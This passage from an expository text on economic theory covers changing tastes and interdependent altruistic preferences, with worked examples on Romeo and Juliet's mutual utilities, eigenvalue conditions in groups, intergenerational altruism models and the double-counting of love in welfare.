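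With λ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the equilibrium that Bernheim and colleagues derive is as follows:

| Period | Weight on careerist worldview | What she does | Value to her original self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Works late | 4 |
| 1 | 0.78 | Works late | 4.22 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Works late | 4.67 |
| 3 onwards | 0 | Goes home | 4 |

She moves to 0.78 first because going straight to 0.33 would bring forward the day she stops working late. If she could also choose how flexible her next self is, she would make that self as inflexible as possible to slow the change. A self in Hayashi's model has no reason to do this, because her successor always carries out the plan she would have chosen.

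Hayashi's axiom makes optimal plans easier to calculate, but it assumes that the careerist's problem never arises. However, Bernheim and colleagues also need to compare utilities across worldviews. Their claim that people are happier with either activity under the easygoing worldview is meaningless unless the 4 and the 6 are on the same scale. Reports of happiness might provide some evidence of whether they are, if easygoing people and careerists use words like "happy" in the same way.

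### Deciding on behalf of someone who does not exist yet

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person whose values will change *should* decide using a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. If the student gives equal weight to her present and future selves, the recitals are worth (0 + 10)/2 = 5 and the pop concerts are worth 6. This is the same calculation as Bernheim and colleagues' with λ = 0.5, but here the weight expresses a judgement about how much each self should count. The student could also give weight to her past self, the child who hated all concerts.

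Averaging requires a common scale too. If we doubled the Bartók lover's utilities, the recitals would be worth 10 instead of 5, and the student should take the course. She could try to fix the scale with something the change of taste doesn't affect, such as how badly she wants to avoid a toothache. But she would have to judge that both selves mind the toothache equally, and she can't infer that from either self's choices.

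L. A. Paul raises an earlier difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences change what a person values and also teach her something she could not have learned otherwise, such as what it is like to be a parent. If loving Bartók is like this, the student can't judge the value of her later self's life by imagining it. In Hayashi's model, however, she knows every possible successor's utility function in advance.

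She could ask people who have taken the course. Their reports might give her a reasonable estimate of how satisfied she would be, and for a taste in music that may be all she needs. Paul doubts that such estimates are enough for the largest decisions, because a person who relies on them alone sets aside her own view of what her life should be like. Paul suggests that we can instead choose an experience to discover who we will become.

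Hayashi's φ could partly represent this attitude. It depends on both the present preference and the next one, so it can give extra value to any successor whose preference is new. The value of discovery is harder to represent, because discovery requires that the student not already know what she will find. The model would need uncertainty about the next self's preference, but lives in Hayashi's model are deterministic.

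## Caring about what other people want

The student in Hayashi's model cares about her later self, who doesn't care about her in return. We can therefore calculate each self's utility in turn, starting with the last. Two people who care about each other, such as Romeo and Juliet, are harder to model because each one's happiness depends partly on the other's.

### Romeo and Juliet

Suppose Romeo and Juliet each eat some spaghetti, which gives them the *private utilities* u₁ and u₂. Their total utilities, U₁ and U₂, also depend on each other:

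U₁ = u₁ + aU₂,

U₂ = u₂ + bU₁.

One unit of Juliet's total utility is worth a units to Romeo, and one unit of his is worth b units to her. Substituting Juliet's equation into Romeo's gives U₁ = u₁ + au₂ + abU₁. Unless ab = 1, the solution is

U₁ = (u₁ + au₂)/(1 − ab),

U₂ = (u₂ + bu₁)/(1 − ab).

With u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 4, the results are as follows:

| Weights | Romeo's total | Juliet's total |
|---|---|---|
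| a = b = 0.5 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| a = b = 0.9 | 29.47 | 30.53 |
| a = b = 1 | No solution | No solution |
| a = b = 2 | −3.33 | −2.67 |

The last row makes little sense. Romeo and Juliet both enjoy their dinner, and each is glad when the other is happy, yet both totals are negative. Another unit of private utility for Romeo would lower his total by a third of a unit.

To see what goes wrong, we can let their happiness build up over time. In Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), Romeo and Juliet wear flimsy clothing and have "hedonimeters" on their abdomens, so each can see how happy the other is. Suppose each reacts to the other's previous reading, and both readings start at 0:

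| Reading | Weights of 0.5 | Weights of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 10, 8 |
| 3 | 4.5, 6 | 18, 24 |
| 4 | 5, 6.25 | 50, 40 |

With weights of 0.5, the readings approach the solution. With weights of 2, they grow forever and never get near the negative numbers that solve the equations. Each time happiness goes from Romeo to Juliet and back, it is multiplied by ab, so Romeo's total is

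U₁ = (u₁ + au₂)(1 + ab + (ab)² + …).

If a and b are not negative, the series has a finite sum only when ab is less than 1, and the sum is then 1/(1 − ab).

This condition doesn't require us to compare Romeo's happiness with Juliet's. If we halve all the numbers on her scale, a doubles and b halves, so ab stays the same.

In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) studied when such equations determine a unique utility for every allocation of goods, and which systems lead to the same preferences over allocations. With two people, the feedback doesn't affect those preferences. Dividing by 1 − ab rescales Romeo's utility, but he still ranks allocations by u₁ + au₂. He would make the same choices if his concern for Juliet covered only her enjoyment of her own dinner, and not her happiness for him.

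More love can make both people worse off. Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out in 1988 that someone who comes to love an unhappy person more will share more of that person's unhappiness, which the unhappy person then sees. Suppose u₁ = 2, u₂ = −4 and b = 0.5. If a rises from 0.25 to 0.5, Romeo's total falls from 1.14 to 0 and Juliet's falls from −3.43 to −4.

### Larger groups

For a group, we can put the weights in a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's total utility. The equations become U = u + AU, and repeated substitution gives

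U = u + Au + A²u + A³u + ….

Au contains each person's pleasure in the private utilities of the people they love. A²u contains the pleasure that comes through two links, such as Romeo's pleasure in Juliet's pleasure in her nurse's dinner.

An *eigenvalue* of A is a number by which A multiplies some pattern of utilities. If A multiplies a pattern by 1.2, the pattern grows by 20 per cent at every step and the series diverges. The series converges for all private utilities exactly when every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. If no weight is negative, it is enough for the largest eigenvalue to be below 1. For Romeo and Juliet the eigenvalues are √(ab) and −√(ab), so the condition is again ab < 1.

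The condition can fail for a group even if it holds for every pair. Suppose everyone gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the others. For any pair, ab is 0.01. But in a group of n people the largest eigenvalue is 0.1 × (n − 1), which reaches 1 when there are 11 people. If everyone has a private utility of 1, each person's total utility is 1.67 in a group of five and 10 in a group of ten. With 11 people there is no solution, and with 12 the solution is −10 each.

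In larger groups the feedback also changes what people want. If three friends each give a weight of 0.4 to each of the others, each ranks allocations as if a friend's private utility had a weight of 0.67. The weight rises because when one friend enjoys her dinner, the other two are pleased for her and also for each other.

The equations have a solution if each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1. The theory of *dominant-diagonal* matrices, which Bergstrom applies to these equations, is more general because the weights only have to pass this test for some choice of units for each person's utility. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.25. If we measure Romeo's utility in units three times as large, the weights become 0.67 and 0.75, both below 1. Economists use the same mathematics to check whether an economy can produce more than it uses up, which is impossible if, for example, a tonne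 of steel takes two tonnes of coal to make and a tonne of coal takes two tonnes of steel.

Negative weights represent spite. If a = 2 and b = −1, Juliet resents Romeo's happiness, and ab is −2. The equations have a unique solution, with totals of 3.33 for Romeo and 0.67 for Juliet, but the hedonimeter readings swing ever more widely around it. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, therefore distinguish uniqueness from stability for a pair. If we exclude explosive cases, uniqueness requires only ab < 1, whatever the weights' signs, while stability requires ab to lie between −1 and 1.

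### Sharing a limited supply

Romeo and Juliet can disagree about how to divide dinner because each is too generous. Suppose they have 10 units of spaghetti, x units give a private utility of √x, and a = b = 2. The equations for total utility don't work here, but we can still let Romeo rank allocations by u₁ + 2u₂ and Juliet by u₂ + 2u₁. Each then wants the other to have 8 units. With these private utilities, each wants the other to have more than the other wants to have exactly when ab is greater than 1. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, identified this case and showed that if we exclude it, two people can reach a market equilibrium with voluntary gifts.

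Economists had reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether people who care about each other use resources efficiently. Kenneth Arrow found in 1981 that gifts among three people can be inefficient, but Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra showed in 2020 that people who care about each other do use resources efficiently in a broad class of games. Heifetz and colleagues explain the conflict by looking at how one person's actions affect another. If Romeo's actions affect Juliet only through his happiness, and their feelings do not amplify each other without limit, an equilibrium is efficient, meaning that no change would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

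This argument doesn't apply if Romeo's dinner leaves less for Juliet. In one of their examples, a = 2, b = 0.25, and each starts with one unit of spaghetti. They can trade spaghetti for money but can't give it away. Each ends up eating one unit, and the spaghetti contributes 6 to Romeo's total and 2.5 to Juliet's. If Romeo ate only 0.3 units and Juliet ate 1.7, it would contribute about 6.3 to his total and 2.9 to hers.

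Allowing gifts would solve this problem for two people, but not always for three. If two parents love the same child, each benefits from the other's gifts to the child, so each may give too little, hoping the other will give instead.

### Chains of generations

The simplest model of a family has each generation care about its own consumption and the next generation's total utility:

Uₜ = uₜ + δUₜ₊₁.

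If there is a last generation, we can solve for its utility first and work backward. Any δ gives a solution, because no generation's utility feeds back into itself. A mother could even value each unit of her daughter's total utility at 2 units of her own.

If a family never ends and every generation has a private utility of 1, a generation's total is 1 + δ + δ² + …, which is finite only if δ is less than 1. Even then, the equations have more than one solution. With δ = 0.5, every generation could have a total of 2, but successive generations could also have totals of 3, 4, 6, 10, …. In this second solution, each generation is happier only because the next one will be happier still, and so on forever. We can exclude such solutions by requiring the totals to stay below some limit. Infinite matrices can cause other problems, such as having more than one inverse, but Bergstrom showed that the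 theory of dominant-diagonal matrices extends to them satisfactorily.

People also care about their parents. Miles Kimball modelled this *two-sided altruism* in 1987 with the equation

Uₜ = uₜ + aUₜ₋₁ + bUₜ₊₁.

In a family with infinitely many generations, each generation's weights on its parents and children must add up to less than 1. Suppose both are 0.4. A woman then ranks allocations as if her daughter's private utility counted half as much as her own, her grandchild's a quarter as much, and so on, with the same weights for her ancestors. She and her daughter agree about how to divide resources between the daughter and later generations, since both count each of those generations half as much as the one before. But they disagree about transfers between themselves.

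If the weights are 0.2 for parents and 0.9 for children, a family of any finite length has a solution. But in an endless family, each later generation would count 1.18 times as much as the one before, so the total would be infinite.

In Kimball's model, a woman's preferences about her descendants don't depend on how her ancestors lived. This excludes families in which people feel obliged to leave their children at least as much as they inherited.

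*Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) shows that when generations overlap and people care about the well-being of both their parents and their children, preferences become *future-biased*, meaning that people are more impatient about distant trade-offs than about near ones. Their preferences can therefore reverse as the date of a trade-off approaches, and governments that represent the living at different times can want different policies. The current government may then have an incentive to set up a pay-as-you-go pension system, in which workers' contributions fund retirees' pensions.

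### Caring about grandchildren directly

In a chain where each generation cares only about the next, a grandmother cares about her granddaughter only because her son does. Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, also let her care about her granddaughter directly. They start with her preferences over endless sequences of consumption, and give axioms under which these preferences have the form

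U₀ = u(c₀) + αG(U₁) + α²G(U₂) + α³G(U₃) + …,

where α is between 0 and 1, and G is an increasing function that converts a generation's total utility into its value for the grandmother.

One of the axioms, *altruism stationarity*, applies when two sequences give the grandmother the same consumption and her son the same total utility, but she prefers one for the sake of later generations. She must still prefer it if we remove her son from the family and everyone after him moves one generation closer to her. If she cared about later generations only through her son, she could not have had the original preference.

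The axioms also limit the slope of G to (1 − α)/α. If α is 0.5, for example, the weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, … add up to 1, so the slope of G can't exceed 1. This is the same kind of limit we needed for groups, because raising every later generation's total by one unit must not be worth more than one unit to the grandmother.

Suppose α = 0.5 and G multiplies total utility by 0.8. The grandmother then gives weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to the total utilities of the next three generations. To find how much she values her granddaughter's *private* utility, we add the direct weight, 0.2, to the weight that comes through her son, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16:

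| Whose private utility | Weight for the grandmother | Weight for the son |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 1 | 0 |
| Son | 0.4 | 1 |
| Granddaughter | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Great-granddaughter | 0.324 | 0.36 |

The weight falls by 60 per cent after the first generation but by only 10 per cent after each later one, a pattern called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose the son could give up one unit of private utility to give his daughter two. His mother would want him to, since 2 × 0.36 is more than 0.4. He would refuse, as she would in his place, since 2 × 0.4 is less than 1.

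Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced quasi-hyperbolic discounting in 1968 as a model of imperfect altruism, and treated constant discounting as perfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici reverse this, because discounting is constant when nobody cares directly about their grandchildren. They also argue that disagreements between generations are a weaker reason for paternalistic policies if they come from deeper altruism rather than irrationality.

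The disagreements can still be costly, as Pearce (2008), in *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans*, found for generations who eat from the same cake. Suppose the cake has 100 slices, x slices give a private utility of √x, and the family ends with the granddaughter. The grandmother eats first, knowing that her son will then divide the rest as he likes:

| | Slices | Total utility | Slices after a transfer | Total utility |
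|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother | 79.7 | 11.20 | 77.7 | 11.28 |
| Son | 17.5 | 4.86 | 17.5 | 5.06 |
| Granddaughter | 2.8 | 1.67 | 4.8 | 2.19 |

Everyone would be better off if two slices went from the grandmother to the granddaughter. But if the grandmother left two more slices, her son would eat most of them, so she eats them herself.

Galperti and Strulovici have the grandmother evaluate her descendants' lives with her own utility function, and suggest that she may do this because she has no better guess about the preferences of people who will live long after her. In their model, she therefore can't hope or worry that her great-granddaughter will have different tastes.

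### Kind only to the kind

All these equations describe people who care how satisfied others are, whatever satisfies them. They don't cover the parent who hopes her son will *want* to practise the piano, because his total utility is a number that doesn't show what he wants. They also don't cover someone who wants to be generous to generous people but not to selfish ones.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, whose work on temptation Ji builds on, developed a framework for people like this in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions* (2016). In their framework, a *behavioural type* describes a person's observable characteristics and personality, and how someone ranks outcomes can depend on the other person's type.

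Suppose Kim is dividing money with another person. She can share it, so that both get 5, or keep most of it, so that she gets 8 and the other person gets 1. If the other person is like her, she values each option by adding their money to her own. Otherwise she counts only her own. Sam always counts only his own money. With someone like herself, Kim values sharing at 10 and keeping most of the money at 9, so she shares. With Sam, she values sharing at 5 and keeping most of the money at 8, so she keeps most of it.

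| | With a Kim | With a Sam |
|---|---|---|
| **Kim** | Shares | Keeps |
| **Sam** | Keeps | Keeps |

One definition of a kind person is someone who shares with kind people and nobody else. In this table, only Kims can be kind under that definition, even though it sounds circular. If only Kims are kind, then Kims share with exactly the kind people and Sams don't. If only Sams were kind, they would have to share with each other, and they don't. If both were kind, Kims would have to share with Sams, and they don't. If nobody were kind, Sams would fit the definition because they share with nobody, so they would be kind, which is a contradiction.

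We can also describe the types in stages, as we did for Pivato's. We first record only whether someone ever shares, which Kims sometimes do and Sams never do. We can then describe Kims, without using the word "kind", as people who share only with those who sometimes share.

This method fails for two clubs whose members share only with their own club:

| | With a member of club A | With a member of club B |
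|---|---|---|
| **Member of club A** | Shares | Keeps |
| **Member of club B** | Keeps | Shares |

Members of both clubs sometimes share, and no later stage separates them. The definition of kindness doesn't distinguish them either, because it holds whether only club A is kind or only club B is. The clubs' preferences are consistent, but we can't tell the types apart without their labels. If the clubs wore different scarves, we could describe their members by what they wear. This is one use for the observable characteristics in a behavioural type.

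Gul and Pesendorfer construct a canonical space of behavioural types and give a condition for when a collection of types is equivalent to a component of that space. For a small collection like these, we can reasonably test whether circularity is avoidable by checking whether the stages eventually separate every type.

Their reciprocity model also distinguishes true from strategic generosity. Suppose Sam divides some money with Kim, and then Kim divides the same amount with him. If Sam keeps most of the money, she knows his type and keeps most of hers, so he gets 8 + 1 = 9. If he shares and she takes him for a Kim, he gets 5 + 5 = 10. Sam therefore has a selfish reason to share, and Kim can't infer that someone is kind from the fact that he shared. For Kim, sharing is better by 1 with another Kim and worse by 3 with a Sam, so she should share only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that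 he is kind. To work out what Sam expects her to think, we would need hierarchies like those of Ida and Joe. But Ida wanted to know Joe's type only to predict what he would do, whereas Kim cares about Sam's type even after his last decision.

### Does love count twice?

Romeo and Juliet's private utilities add up to 6, and with weights of 0.5 their totals add up to 12. A common objection to adding up the totals is that it counts the same dinner twice, once for the person who eats it and again for the person who is glad about it.

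Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* illustrates the problem with a couple considering a car that costs €13,000. The husband would pay €6,000 for his own use of it and €2,000 for his wife's enjoyment, and she would pay €5,000 for her own use and €2,000 for his enjoyment. These amounts add up to €15,000, but the couple should not buy the car. If he paid €7,000 and she paid €6,000, each would pay €1,000 more than their own use was worth to them, and each would also be sorry about the other's loss. The €15,000 total counts what each gains from the other's enjoyment of the car but leaves out what each loses when the other pays for it.

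The answer is different if people care about something more specific than each other's overall happiness. The economist Michael Jones-Lee made this point about spending on safety in the early 1990s. If a woman wants her brother to be safe but doesn't care how much money he has, her concern is an additional reason to make the roads safer, and it is correct to add what she would pay for his safety.

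The car example shows that altruism doesn't change which purchases are efficient, as long as people care about each other's overall happiness and nobody is spiteful. Altruism can still affect whom a policy should help. Suppose Romeo loves Juliet with a weight of 0.5 and she doesn't love him. The sum of their totals is u₁ + 1.5u₂, so a planner who maximises it would favour Juliet. If both weights were 0.5, the sum would be 2(u₁ + u₂), and the double counting would make no difference. The objection is therefore strongest when some people are loved more than others. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a utilitarian who counts preferences about how other people fare doesn't treat everyone as an equal, because how much someone's interests matter then depends on how many other people care about them.

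One reply is that Romeo's pleasure is a real experience in addition to Juliet's. If a doctor can save only one of two patients, and one has a family who would grieve, the grief is an extra harm, not the same harm counted again. This reply is convincing if utility measures how people feel, but less so if utility only represents their preferences, because Romeo might want Juliet to flourish even if he would never hear about it.

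A planner who counts people's concern for others in the total must also count their spite, unless some preferences are excluded. If three people each give a stranger's private utility a weight of −0.5, it counts for 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 in the total, so the planner should make her miserable. John Harsanyi avoided this by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism and envy, from the calculation. A planner could exclude spite and still count love, but this requires a moral judgement that can't be derived from the utilities.

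Counting love more than once also has an advantage in Galperti and Strulovici's model. Suppose a planner gives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 to the total utilities of the grandmother, the son and the granddaughter. The grandmother's private utility then counts for 1, and the son's for 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The granddaughter's counts for 0.25 through her own total utility, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 through her father's and 0.36 through her grandmother's, which makes 0.81. Each generation's private utility counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the planner's plans are consistent over time, although the family's are not. If the planner applied the same weights to private utilities, the plans would also be consistent, but the granddaughter would count for less than a third as much.
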